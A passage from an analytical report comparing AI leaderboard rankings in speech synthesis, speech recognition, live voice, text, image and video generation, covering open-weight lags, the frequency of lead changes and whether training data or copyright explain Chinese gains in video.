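|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Realtime TTS 1.5 Max (Inworld), 1208 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (Google), 1204 | 4 |
| 3 June | Fun-Realtime-TTS (Alibaba), 1219 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (Google), 1214 | 5 |
| 22 June | Fun-Realtime-TTS (Alibaba), 1224 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (Google), 1222 | 2 |
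| Late July | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus (Alibaba), 1236 | Simba 3.2 (Speechify), 1234 | 2 |
| 2 August | Simba 3.2 (Speechify), 1229 | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus (Alibaba), 1227 | 2 |

The spring row comes from an edition of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard that lacks the models released in May. When Alibaba first took the lead, Artificial Analysis's *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026) put the top five within 24 points, and Alibaba's score had an error of ±16 after 962 comparisons. The order had barely changed in Artificial Analysis's 22 June edition. A newer Alibaba model then took first place on 20 July, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布语音合成大模型Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS，登顶Artificial Analysis榜首* (2026). The next figures, in The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition*, put Speechify, known for an app that reads documents aloud, two points behind. A five-point lead means winning 50.7% of votes,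 so the distinction between first and second in this table is close to meaningless. Google, Inworld, Alibaba and Speechify all seem to have reached about the same level between January and July.

Companies can reach that level quickly. In the August table, the December 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS has 1037 points, and Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, which came four months later, has 175 more. Alibaba's Qwen3 TTS Flash, from September 2025, ranks 79th of 92 with 933 points. Ten months later, Alibaba had a model that would win 84% of votes against it.

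ElevenLabs broke the tie on 28 September 2026 with Eleven v4. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) announced in *Eleven v4* that the model ranked first, and it was still first on 18 November, with 1341 points in Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*. That is 112 points above the best score in August. If the scale has stayed the same, Eleven v4 would win about 66% of votes against Simba 3.2. In ElevenLabs' own blind tests, listeners preferred the model to its competitors 65% to 81% of the time, so the 66% estimate is at the low end of the company's range. The lead is probably real, though a shift in the scale, like the one that reordered the image board in the summer, could account for part of the 112 points.

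Google had launched a competitor, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, five days earlier. *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model and a cheaper version took the top two places on a benchmark from the start-up Hume AI. Alan Cowen, who founded Hume AI and later moved to Google, co-wrote Google's announcement. The result may well be sound, but it is weaker evidence than first place on a benchmark with no such connection to the winner.

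Alibaba also has a claim to first place. In late September its Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS led Artificial Analysis's other English board with 1177 points, according to 华尔街见闻's *阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一* (2026). All models on that board clone the same recorded voices. ElevenLabs offers many voices, and some of its lead on the main board may come from listeners liking the speakers it chose. But the 华尔街见闻 report dates from about the time of Eleven v4's launch, perhaps before that model had enough votes to appear.

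### The open-weight lag in synthesis

Artificial Analysis counted 15 open-weight models among the 92 on its August leaderboard. The highest-rated of the 15 was Fish Audio S2 Pro, released in March 2026, with 1123 points. The earliest closed model rated at least as high was MiniMax's Speech 2.6 HD, from October 2025, with 1132. S2 Pro's backward lag was five months at release. No higher-rated open-weight model had appeared by 2 August, so the lag had grown to ten months.

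The table follows the best open-weight models since 2023. As in the table for images, the range allows for error in the ratings.

| Open-weight model | Released | Rating | First closed model at that level | Lag in months | Range | Votes against best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS v2 | Nov 2023 | 914 | Azure Neural, Sep 2018 | 62 | 62–86 | 25% |
| Kokoro 82M v1.0 | Jan 2025 | 1055 | Google Studio, Feb 2023 | 23 | 17–23 | 43% |
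| Step Audio EditX | Feb 2026 | 1108 | Speech-02-HD, Mar 2025 | 11 | 4–30 | 38% |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | Mar 2026 | 1123 | Speech 2.6 HD, Oct 2025 | 5 | 2–12 | 40% |

On these figures the lag fell from more than five years to five months. The first number is hard to believe because Azure Neural, a Microsoft service that Artificial Analysis dates to September 2018, outscores several models from 2024 and 2025. Microsoft has probably improved the voices since then without changing the name. So the lag of XTTS v2, from the German start-up Coqui, is best given only as "years".

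The fall from 23 months to five is more reliable, although listeners would hardly have noticed it. Kokoro, a tiny model with 82 million parameters, would win 43% of votes against the best closed model of its time, and Fish Audio S2 Pro would win 40% against the best closed model of March 2026. The open-weight model was therefore slightly further behind in points on the later date, even though it was far fewer months behind.

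This is because closed models hardly improved for a year and a half. Their best rating rose from 1097 in August 2023 to 1109 in March 2025, less than a point a month. Over the next 16 months it rose by 120 points, or 7.5 a month. An interval of ±14 points therefore spans about four months of progress at the later pace and nearly four years at the earlier one. This is why the estimated lag for Step Audio EditX, from the Chinese company StepFun, ranges from four months to 30. Two more points would reduce its lag from 11 months to four.

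The five-month lag is more likely to be too short than too long, partly because the August table omits Inworld's TTS 1 Max. That model was on the leaderboard in spring with 1165 points, 44 more than Fish Audio S2 Pro. It ranked first by November 2025, so Fish Audio's lag was at least four months. Inworld had described the model in a technical report in July 2025, and if customers could already use the same version then, the lag was eight months. ElevenLabs also let people try an early version of Eleven v3 from June 2025, though Artificial Analysis dates the model to February 2026.

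By autumn the gap in points had grown. Fish Audio S2 Pro would win 35% of votes against Simba 3.2 and, if the scale has not changed, only 22% against Eleven v4. Fish Audio has released a better model, S2.1 Pro, with 1139 points, but it isn't among the open-weight models on the leaderboard.

For many buyers, price matters more than a hundred-point lead on the leaderboard. Kokoro costs $0.65 per million characters through a hosting service, while Eleven v3 costs $100. But closed models can be cheap too. Simba 3.2, which ranked first in August, costs $10, less than the $15 for Fish Audio S2 Pro.

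All of this covers only English, in American and British accents. Artificial Analysis also ranks models that clone a given voice in nine other languages, including Spanish and Vietnamese, with native speakers as raters. Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) introduced a separate board on 30 September for open-source and multilingual models. Neither board has existed long enough to show how lags in those languages have changed.

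### Specialists and language-model companies

At least five of the ten highest-rated models in August came from companies that specialise in voice: two from Inworld and one each from Speechify, Cartesia and ElevenLabs. Google and Alibaba had one each. OpenAI's best entry was still TTS-1 HD, which ranked 26th nearly three years after its release, and Amazon's best ranked 42nd.

The order among language models is very different. IT之家 reported that on Arena's text board for 16–22 November 2026, Google held the first three places, Meta was fourth and Anthropic's newest model was seventh. None of the voice specialists sells a competing chatbot model, and Anthropic has no model on the speech board. Alibaba was level with the best in synthesis, but its highest-ranked language model was 26th. Google is the only company near the top of both lists. A company evidently doesn't need to rank well in language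 models to rank well in synthesis, and OpenAI's case suggests that ranking well in language models isn't enough either, at least for a company that gives synthesis little attention.

Some of the specialists are no longer small. ElevenLabs (2026) puts its own value at $22 billion after a sale of employees' shares in September, up from $9 million at its first funding round in 2022. Its business grew even while other companies held first place on the leaderboard. *Factcheck* puts its annual revenue at the end of 2025 at between $330 million and $350 million, when Inworld's model outranked its own. Customers were clearly buying something besides leaderboard rank, such as its library of voices and its tools for building telephone agents.

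China's lag in speech synthesis is close to zero, much shorter than its lag in language models. MiniMax's Speech 2.8 HD, released in February 2026, was one month behind Inworld. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus came out in the same month as Simba 3.2, the first American model rated above it. The United States regained a clear lead with Eleven v4, if ElevenLabs, which has offices in New York and London, is counted as American. Eleven v4 was last recorded in first place seven weeks after its release.

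In speech too, "Chinese" and "open-weight" describe different groups of models. Alibaba and MiniMax keep their best voice models closed, while the five best open-weight models in August included one from the French company Mistral and one from NVIDIA.

Some ratings near the top are unstable. xAI's voice was fifth on 22 June with 1200 points. On 2 August the only entry that matches it, now under the name SpaceXAI, was 27th with 1101 points and just 561 votes. Artificial Analysis probably restarted the voice's vote count, since a model with a long voting record would not normally fall 99 points in six weeks.

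Another difficulty is that good synthetic speech is now hard to tell from a recording of a person. *TTSDS2*, a study of ways to evaluate such speech, describes recent systems as indistinguishable from real speakers. Of the 16 automatic measures it compared, only its own correlated above 0.5 with listeners' opinions in every setting. Listeners' votes remain the better guide, but when two voices both pass for human, listeners are choosing the delivery they like. ElevenLabs built Eleven v4 around emotional delivery, and the model's large lead suggests that delivery could still be improved after naturalness had stopped separating the best models.

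### Counting wrong words

The standard measure of recognition is the word error rate, which Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* defines as

word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose a speaker says "please send the invoice to our office in Leeds today", which is ten words, and the model transcribes it as "please send invoice to our office in leads later today". The model has dropped "the", replaced "Leeds" with "leads" and added "later". Three errors in ten words give a word error rate of 30%. Each error counts the same, although only the one in the town's name would misdirect the invoice. The rate can exceed 100% if the model adds many extra words.

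Before calculating error rates, testers remove differences that don't matter, such as capitalization and punctuation. Their rules and recordings vary, so error rates from different leaderboards can't be compared.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) describes the largest public comparison, which tests more than 60 open and closed systems on 11 sets of recordings. It also measures speed, in seconds of audio transcribed per second. Artificial Analysis runs a smaller test, the *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which bases half its score on speech addressed to voice agents and a quarter each on parliamentary speeches and earnings calls.

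### Where open-weight recognition still trails

OpenAI, a mostly closed developer, released Whisper, the best-known open-weight speech recogniser, in September 2022 and a third large version in November 2023. Other developers' models have since passed it in accuracy. In November 2025, Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* listed open-weight models from NVIDIA, IBM and Microsoft as the most accurate in English, ahead of the closed systems on the board. The open-weight lag on that board was therefore zero for short English recordings.

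In all three models, an encoder turns the sound into a compact series of numbers, and a language model then writes the words. The language model helps where the sound is ambiguous, for example by choosing "Leeds" over "leads" in an office address, but it makes the models slower. NVIDIA's Canary Qwen 2.5B uses this design and has an average error rate of 5.63%, according to NVIDIA's *What is the single most accurate open-source speech recognition model available* (2026). The company's simpler Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 has a rate of 6.05%, and NVIDIA gives its speed as 3,386 times real time, enough to transcribe an hour of audio in about a second. For someone with a large archive, about four fewer wrong words in a thousand will rarely be worth a much longer wait.

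Open-weight models do a little worse on Artificial Analysis's test. The table gives the results for version 2.0, from early 2026, as The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reported them. The last column assumes 150 spoken words a minute.

| Model | Weights | Word error rate | Errors in ten minutes of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 (ElevenLabs) | Closed | 2.3% | 35 |
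| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Closed | 2.9% | 44 |
| Voxtral Small (Mistral) | Open | 3.0% | 45 |
| Scribe v1 (ElevenLabs) | Closed | 3.2% | 48 |
| Whisper Large v3 (OpenAI) | Open | 4.2% | 63 |
| Qwen3 ASR Flash (Alibaba) | Closed | 5.9% | 89 |
| Nova 2 Omni (Amazon) | Closed | 6.0% | 90 |

Mistral released Voxtral Small in July 2025. Both closed models above it in the table came out later, Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Scribe v2 in January 2026. Voxtral Small therefore had no lag among these models at release, and open-weight developers were only a few months behind by the time of the test. Whisper, which was more than two years old by then, made fewer errors than newer closed services from Alibaba and Amazon, so a company that chose a service because it was closed could easily have ended up with a worse transcript.

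Google came second in transcription even though, according to The Decoder, it didn't train Gemini specifically for the task. A strong general model seems to help recognition more than synthesis, though a specialist came first in recognition too.

Open-weight models have trailed more clearly on long recordings, where Hugging Face found in November 2025 that closed systems still led. Many recognisers can process only a short stretch of audio at once (30 seconds for Whisper), so users have to split a long recording and join the transcripts, and words can disappear or repeat at the cuts. Some closed models also have a limit, though a longer one. Artificial Analysis splits earnings calls into pieces of about nine minutes for models that can't handle the full length, including OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini Transcribe.

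Live transcription is even harder, because the model has to write words before it has heard the rest of the sentence. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (May 2026) named Cartesia, ElevenLabs and Deepgram among the developers with the best combinations of accuracy and speed. All three are voice specialists that sell access to closed models. This doesn't give a lag in months, but a business that needs captions during a call has more reason to pay for a closed service than one transcribing recorded interviews.

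The largest unknown is how the lag varies by language. Hugging Face found that models covering many languages tend to lose accuracy in each one, so the best English model is often a poor choice for a German call centre. Its leaderboard includes a multilingual track, but such tests cover few of the languages people speak. A zero lag in English is no evidence of a zero lag in Swahili or Bengali.

### Live conversation

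The older way to build a spoken assistant is to chain three components. A recogniser transcribes what the user says, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. The alternative is a single model that takes in and produces sound. It can respond to a hesitant or angry tone, which a transcript leaves out, and it avoids the delay of passing output between components.

OpenAI demonstrated a single model, GPT-4o, in May 2024, but most paying ChatGPT users didn't get the new voice until September. The French laboratory Kyutai put its single model, Moshi, online in July and published the weights in September. As with Sora and Kling, which came first depends on whether one counts demonstrations or releases. Moshi's early release doesn't mean it matched GPT-4o in quality, since it was built on a small language model with far less knowledge. Google launched Gemini Live in August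 2024, and Alibaba released the weights of Qwen2.5-Omni in March 2025 and Qwen3-Omni that September.

The first single models were much faster than the chains of their day. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's average response time as 320 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for its earlier chain with GPT-4, and Kyutai gave about 200 milliseconds for Moshi. Chains have since become faster. Staniszewski and Dabkowski put the median time to first speech at about 150 milliseconds for Eleven v4 Turbo, the quick version of Eleven v4, and at 262 to 814 milliseconds for its competitors. Those are ElevenLabs' own measurements, and they cover only the last step of a chain. If a chain also takes 300 milliseconds to detect that the user has finished and 400 to produce the language model's first words, the user waits 850 milliseconds with Eleven v4 Turbo.

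Artificial Analysis also counts silence at the start of a clip as part of the delay, so a model that sends its first audio after 100 milliseconds but begins with 250 milliseconds of silence gets a time of 350 milliseconds.

Early single models were faster than chains but weaker at reasoning. On Big Bench Audio, a test of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI reported 65.6% for its live voice model of December 2024 and 82.8% for the successor it released in August 2025. GPT-4o scored about 92% when it read the same questions as text. The language model in a chain also reads text, so it loses little accuracy beyond what the recogniser's mistakes cause.

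The quality of a chain's answers should therefore follow the language-model ranking closely, because a developer can put the best available language model in the middle. Single models follow the ranking less closely. The drop from 92% to 65.6% happened within one company's family of models, and a drop that large could put a strong language-model developer behind a weaker one that handles sound better.

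Voice quality follows the language-model ranking even less. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI released in May 2026 for live conversation, ranked 43rd on Artificial Analysis's synthesis board in August, with 1062 points and an expected 28% of votes against Simba 3.2. The earliest closed model rated at least as high was Google's Studio voice from February 2023, so GPT-Realtime-2 was 39 months behind in voice quality. It also cost about $192 per million characters, 19 times as much as Simba 3.2. Listeners on that board hear prepared clips, so the ranking doesn't measure how well GPT-Realtime-2 understands a question or how quickly it answers, which are the main reasons to pay for it.

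## How often the lead changes hands in each medium

Between December 2025 and November 2026, the lead clearly passed from one company to another three times in image generation, twice each in text and video, and once in speech synthesis. A change counts as clear when the new leader's margin over the old leader is larger than the combined error of their ratings. By that standard, the lead did not change hands noticeably faster in image, video or speech generation than in language models.

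### First place on Arena's text board

Google began the period in first place with Gemini 3 Pro, and *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* (AI Info Trend) still listed it first in early 2026. Arena added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 6 February, and *Claude Opus 4.6, leader of the leaderboards* (Ríos, 2026) reported it in first place the next day.

Anthropic's lead was small. In spring, Opus 4.6 had 1502 points (±6) in Codesota's *AI Text Arena*, while AI Info Trend's *Which AI Model Reigns Supreme in 2026?* listed Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1493. The older Gemini 3 Pro, which Opus 4.6 had replaced as leader, ranked lower still, in fifth place on 8 April in MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). Opus 4.6 was therefore at least nine points ahead of it. A nine-point lead just exceeds the combined error of about 8.5 points, but it means winning only 51% of votes.

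Anthropic then stayed first for almost eight months. The evidence for May and June is thin, but Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, listed a bet on Opus 4.6 being the best model on 13 June at 100%. IT之家 reported that Anthropic held the first five places in the second week of July, with Meta sixth. A rival probably didn't lead in May, since it would likely still have been near the top in July.

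Google regained first place on Arena's text leaderboard around 1 October, when Gemini 4 Argon debuted with 1525 points, 16 more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*). Two weeks later the margin was 18 points (杨, 2026, *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*), well above the combined error of about eight, so the lead had clearly changed hands. By early November Gemini 4 Carbon had replaced Argon at the top.

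The date Google regained the lead depends on the leaderboard. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Gemini 4 Argon only tied OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google was still limiting it to selected users (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google took first place on that index on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In the first week of November, Google led both rankings, according to Souissi's *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026).

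### The four media compared

The table uses Arena for text, images and video, and Artificial Analysis's main English leaderboard for speech. The typical margin is the median lead over the next company across the dated leaderboards.

| Medium | Changes of company in first place | Clear changes | Longest time in first place | Typical margin in points | Countries in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
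| Text | 2 | 2 | Anthropic, almost 8 months | 15 | 1 (US) |
| Images | 3 | 3 | OpenAI, over 7 months and continuing | 29 | 1 (US) |
| Video | 2 | 2 | Google, over 5 months and continuing | 22 | 2 (US, China) |
| Speech synthesis | 3 | 1 | Inworld, 5 to 6 months | 2, before Eleven v4 | 2 (US, and China in ties only) |

The counts assume that no model briefly took first place between the dated leaderboards. This assumption is least certain for video in the autumn. The speech row counts ElevenLabs as American.

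The image count depends on the leaderboard used. On Artificial Analysis's September ratings, GPT Image 1.5 tied with Google's Nano Banana Pro, so Google kept the lead until GPT Image 2 arrived in April. Counted this way, the same releases produced one clear change of lead instead of three.

For language models, the number of lead changes depends even more on the board. On Arena's front-end board, voters compare web pages the models have built. China's Kimi K3 led that board in IT之家's ranking for 13–19 July. By 2 August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led Kimi K3 by 29 points, with a combined error of 19, in IT之家's published scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place in early September, and Anthropic had regained it by mid-November. The front-end board thus had three clear changes in four months, while the text board had one and Arena's image and video boards, as far as the records show, had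 none.

So the low count for text could partly reflect what people ask on the text board. Anthropic's best score there rose by only about seven points between spring and late September. IT之家 reported that in the last week of November, Opus 4.6 was still seventh with 1503 points, one more than the much newer Claude Fable 5.2. On the front-end board that week, Fable 5.2 was first with 1822. Voters evidently find it hard to tell the newest models apart in ordinary conversation, so a new model can't easily take a clear lead.

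### Ties, successors and new rules

Headlines overstate how often the lead changes. In Arena's coding category, for example, a group of models with nearly equal ratings swapped places several times. First place "changed hands" in July when Claude Opus 4.7 overtook Claude Fable 5, which dropped to fifth. Three weeks later Fable 5 was first again, by 1553 points to 1552, with margins of error of ±9 and ±6. In early September it was third with 1551, behind two Opus models tied at 1552.

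All of those models were also Anthropic's own. Companies often replace their own leading model, so the lead seems to change far more often when counted by model instead of by company. The text board had at least six leading models in the period (Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.6, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Argon and Carbon). Across those six, the leading model changed five times but the leading company only twice. One of the two changes of leader that 杨 counts in under two months is Carbon replacing Argon. In late November Carbon was seven points ahead of Argon, with a combined error of 11, so those two were tied as well. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* describes a faster change on another ranking, which Opus 4.8 led for about a week before Fable 5 overtook it.

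Changes to voting rules can also reorder a leaderboard overnight. Since 10 March, Arena has counted video votes only from the person who wrote the prompt. Before that, onlookers on Discord could vote too. On 12 May it began counting comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats with a single model. Voters in those chats tended to favour models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, and Arena now corrects for this. On 26 October it added image votes from agent sessions.

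None of these dates matches a change of lead. The closest is the removal of noisy image prompts on 9 February, 17 days before Google's Nano Banana 2 joined the board and took first place, but that filter applied to its rivals too. New rules therefore probably didn't cause any of the seven clear changes on Arena. It is unclear whether the same is true for speech, because a shift in Artificial Analysis's scale may account for part of Eleven v4's large margin.

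### How chance produces new leaders

Suppose that twelve companies release one model each over a year and that all twelve models are equally good. Each enters the board with a score that luck in the voting has pushed up or down a little, and keeps that score. The second model has a one in two chance of beating the first. The third has a one in three chance of having the highest score so far, the fourth a one in four chance, and so on. The expected number of new leaders is

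1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/12 ≈ 2.1

Even if no company ever made a better model than another, an observer would see first place change companies about twice, as many times as it did on the real text leaderboard. With only five companies, the expected number of changes is 1.3.

Counting a lead change only when the margin exceeds the error removes nearly all false changes. If each score has a 95% interval of ±16 points, a new leader has to be about 23 points ahead of the old one. The expected rate of false changes then falls to roughly one every thirty years.

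Wider intervals make first place change hands more often when the models differ in quality, but have no effect when the models are equal, because then only the order of the scores counts. Suppose one model really is 10 points better than each of ten rivals. With intervals of ±5, which are common on the text board, at least one rival scores higher by chance only 2% of the time. With intervals of ±16, that happens 60% of the time, or 30% if there are only two rivals.

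In speech, the lead passed from one company to another three times. Chance alone could explain two of those changes, which happened between spring and August and had margins of five points or fewer. On a real leaderboard, the uncertainty in a model's score shrinks as votes accumulate, so a model that leads by luck tends to lose first place even when no new model is released.

Early scores can also be too high. GPT-6 Astra entered the front-end board at 1797 ±24 and had fallen to 1764 by November. It kept its lead over Anthropic's best model of early September, but a narrower lead would have disappeared.

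### Entrants, release gaps and margins

Text had no more lead changes than video, even though it had more entrants, which should produce more changes if only by chance. Arena added models from about 27 developers to its text board during the year, about 18 to its text-to-image board and about 13 to its text-to-video board, according to its changelog and the November entries in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*.

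Most of those developers never came near first place, so a better count includes only companies that led or came within the margin of error of the leader. That gives two for images (Google and OpenAI), three for text, three or four for video and five for speech. Meta is the third for text because in early September it was eight points behind Anthropic, with a combined error of 11. On this count the relationship is reversed, since clear lead changes were least frequent in speech, which had the most contenders, and most frequent in images, which had the fewest. Having more contenders may make ties more likely, which would produce more headlines but make it harder for any company to get clearly ahead.

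The time between releases is a little more informative, mainly when a rival goes a long time without releasing a model. Anthropic added a new Opus or Fable model to the text board every six weeks on average, which did little for its score. It held first place mostly while Google had no new model larger than its Flash models, a gap that Artificial Analysis puts at more than seven months. Google's next large model took the lead immediately. In video, Google went nearly eight months between adding Veo 3.1 and Gemini Omni Flash to Arena, and ByteDance took first place during that gap. But Google's Nano Banana 2.1 joined the image board in October without regaining the lead.

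In both images and video, a larger margin went with a longer lead. On Arena, GPT Image 1.5 started 29 points ahead and led for ten weeks, and Nano Banana 2 started 22 points ahead and led for eight. GPT Image 2 started more than 240 points ahead, and OpenAI has held first place since. In video, Seedance 2.0 was 22 points ahead of the next company in May and led for seven weeks. Gemini Omni Flash started 61 points ahead, and Google has apparently stayed first for more than five months.

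Text doesn't fit the pattern, because Anthropic's nine-point lead lasted longer than any other in the table. This is probably because scores on the text board rose by only about one point a month, which makes nine points equal to nine months of progress. The best image rating on Artificial Analysis rose by about 11 points a month, so a 29-point lead there is less than three months of progress. The margin divided by the speed of progress therefore predicts the length of a lead better than the margin alone. This is partly circular, though, because the releases that end a lead also raise the best score, so a board on which nobody overtakes the leader will tend to show slow progress.

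With only one year of data, a predictor could fit all four media by chance. The counts of clear changes are 2, 3, 2 and 1. If all four boards had the same underlying rate, eight changes scattered at random would be at least this uneven 96% of the time, because the only more even split is two each. A count of two in one year is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from one change every four years to seven a year. A researcher would need about 11 years of records to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a medium that averages four changes a year from one that averages two.

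The series are also not independent. Google gained or lost first place in all seven clear changes on Arena, so a different Google release schedule could have altered three of the four counts.

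## Explanations from training data, distribution and copyright

When ByteDance and Alibaba passed Google in video generation in spring 2026, many observers put it down to footage. Chinese companies run some of the world's largest short-video apps, so they have more material to train on. The Financial Times' *Chinese AI groups pull ahead of US rivals in video generation race*, from May 2026, gives a widely repeated version of this argument, and Asia Society had made a similar case in February. It rests on four premises:

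1. A good video model needs a very large amount of footage with accurate descriptions.
2. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, and Kuaishou have such footage and train on it.
3. Their apps also bring them customers and feedback, which improve the next model.
4. American developers have no equivalent library, or face legal limits that Chinese developers don't.

Owning a platform is a poor predictor of which company makes the best video model. This weakens the argument from platform data, which would also have explained why China trails in language models. Anyone can scrape text from the web, whereas video is hard to collect on that scale.

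### What developers do with footage

To learn what words should look like on screen, a text-to-video model needs clips with detailed descriptions, such as "a woman in a red coat turns left while the camera rises." People who upload clips to an app may add a joke and some hashtags, but they probably don't describe the footage in that detail. These clips teach a model very little as uploaded, so developers write their own descriptions.

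*Seedance 1.0* (2025), ByteDance's technical report on an earlier model, explains how the team captioned its training videos. The captions were meant to cover both movement, such as actions and camera work, and what stays the same, such as a character's appearance or the visual style. People annotated a varied set of clips by hand, and the team used these annotations to train a captioning model built on Tarsier2, an existing model that interprets video. When a user types a short prompt, another model rewrites it in the style of the training captions, so the generator receives the kind of text it learned from. Tencent's *HunyuanVideo* (2024) similarly describes filtering the data and writing new captions before training a model with 13 billion parameters.

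Owning an app therefore doesn't guarantee good descriptions. A company with a strong captioning model can describe footage from any source, and Google's Gemini models can also interpret video.

It is harder to say how much the amount of footage matters. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which was compiled by software, reports that MiniMax used four times as much training data for Hailuo 2.3 as for its predecessor. But MiniMax also tripled the number of parameters, so the improvement can't be credited to data alone.

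The figures people usually quote for the size of the Chinese video libraries measure audiences. Asia Society cites Kuaishou's 409 million daily users in the second quarter of 2025, each spending over two hours a day on the app. That is more than 800 million hours of viewing a day, but the total includes a popular clip once for every person who watches it. Much of the underlying footage is probably people talking or dancing in front of a phone, which is of limited use for teaching a model to generate a tracking shot through a burning building.

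It is also unclear how much of this material the companies train on. The Financial Times states that ByteDance and Kuaishou train on it, but doesn't name a source. The claim is plausible, but in a California lawsuit, Ted Entertainment, which runs YouTube channels, alleges that ByteDance scraped YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo. If the allegation is true, ByteDance wanted a competitor's footage even though it already had TikTok's.

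### Platform owners and companies without one

Google, the most important American developer, owns YouTube, so the claim that American developers lack an equivalent library is wrong in its case. The Financial Times itself reports that experts think YouTube gives Google's Veo an edge, and Asia Society concedes the same. Meta owns Instagram and Facebook, yet it was not among China's main American competitors in video in spring 2026, which were Google and xAI. OpenAI tied with Google for first place on Arena in January, although it had no comparable platform when it developed Sora.

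Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. Google led on Arena in the winter, ByteDance in the spring and Google again from June. Each company owned the same platforms throughout, so platform ownership can't explain why the lead changed. It could explain why both companies were near the top, but the evidence for that is mixed. MiniMax has no short-video platform on that scale, and its H3 was about level with Seedance 2.0 on one board in August. Sand.ai, a start-up, took first place on the same board in November. Kuaishou, which has one of the largest libraries, was well behind both ByteDance and Alibaba in June.

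ByteDance's own improvement is also hard to attribute to its video library. It did not acquire a new platform in the two months between Seedance 1.5 Pro and the far better Seedance 2.0, though it may have started using more of the footage it had. Its technical report on Seedance 2.0 instead emphasizes a change of design: the model generates picture and sound jointly in a single framework and accepts text, images, video and audio as reference material.

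The Chinese lag in image generation also tests the data argument. A second of video usually contains at least 24 still frames, so a company with an enormous video library also has an enormous supply of pictures. Yet by September 2026 Chinese image models were about ten months behind American ones on Artificial Analysis's ratings. Defenders of the data argument can reasonably answer that short videos mostly teach movement, and that phone footage contains little of the small lettering and planned layouts that help models earn high image ratings. The argument can then still hold for video, but not as a claim of a general Chinese advantage in visual data.

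### Feedback and customers

Asia Society argues that Chinese platforms release products quickly, collect data on how people use them and then retrain their models. A short-video app records which clips hold people's attention, whereas a video generator records which results its users keep and which requests they try again. The generator's records are better evidence of whether a model followed instructions, and any company with a popular generator has them. 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026), which carries Kuaishou's statement on its third-quarter results, describes such feedback from film festivals, competitions and professional creators. Google can gather the same kind of feedback from its Gemini app.

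Customer demand is a more distinctive Chinese strength. *China Pulls Ahead in AI Video Race* (Gong, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, mostly repeats the Financial Times but adds that demand for AI video comes from micro-dramas, serials with very short episodes made for phones. Chinese producers of these dramas have adopted AI video on a large scale, while Western entertainment companies have been more hesitant. Kuaishou had over four and a half times as many active short dramas a day in September 2026 as in January.

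However, owning the app where people watch short dramas doesn't ensure that producers use the owner's video model. DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* puts the penetration of ByteDance's Seedance in the short-drama industry at nearly 95%, so producers who supply Kuaishou's app very likely use ByteDance's model. That figure is not a market share, because a studio can use several models. Director AI, a start-up that makes cartoons and short dramas, told the Financial Times that it mainly uses Kling but switches to Seedance 2.0 or MiniMax's Hailuo depending on the task and the price.

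### Does copyright law favour Chinese developers?

Copyright could explain the success of companies that own no platform. The argument is that weak enforcement in China lets developers there train on films and television that American developers avoid. Some experts told the Financial Times that Chinese companies have been more aggressive in using copyrighted material. Asia Society cites a 2025 report by the US Trade Representative on piracy in China, but acknowledges that the report doesn't show what any particular model was trained on.

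There is little sign that American developers avoided copyrighted material. Asia Society notes that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all let users generate copyrighted characters when they first released their image and video models. Rights holders have sued many American developers over training. In July 2026 a photography company accused Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its car pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. These are allegations, but they give reason to doubt that American companies trained only on licensed work.

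Companies based in China can still be sued in American courts. Disney and other studios are suing MiniMax in California. MiniMax and ByteDance want customers in the United States, and selling to them exposes both companies to legal claims there.

The lag in image generation is stronger evidence against the copyright argument than against the argument about video libraries. If weak copyright enforcement gave Chinese developers a large advantage, it should help them with photographs and illustrations as well as film.

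American law on training with copyrighted material is unsettled. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, lists three rulings on whether training is fair use, the exception that permits some copying without permission. One court found that ROSS's use of legal material from its competitor Thomson Reuters was not fair use, and an appeals court heard the case in June 2026. In a case against Anthropic, the judge ruled that training a language model was fair use but building a permanent library from pirated books was not, and the parties settled. Meta won on fair use, largely because its opponents argued their case poorly. All three rulings concern text, so developers of video models can't be sure how a court would treat film.

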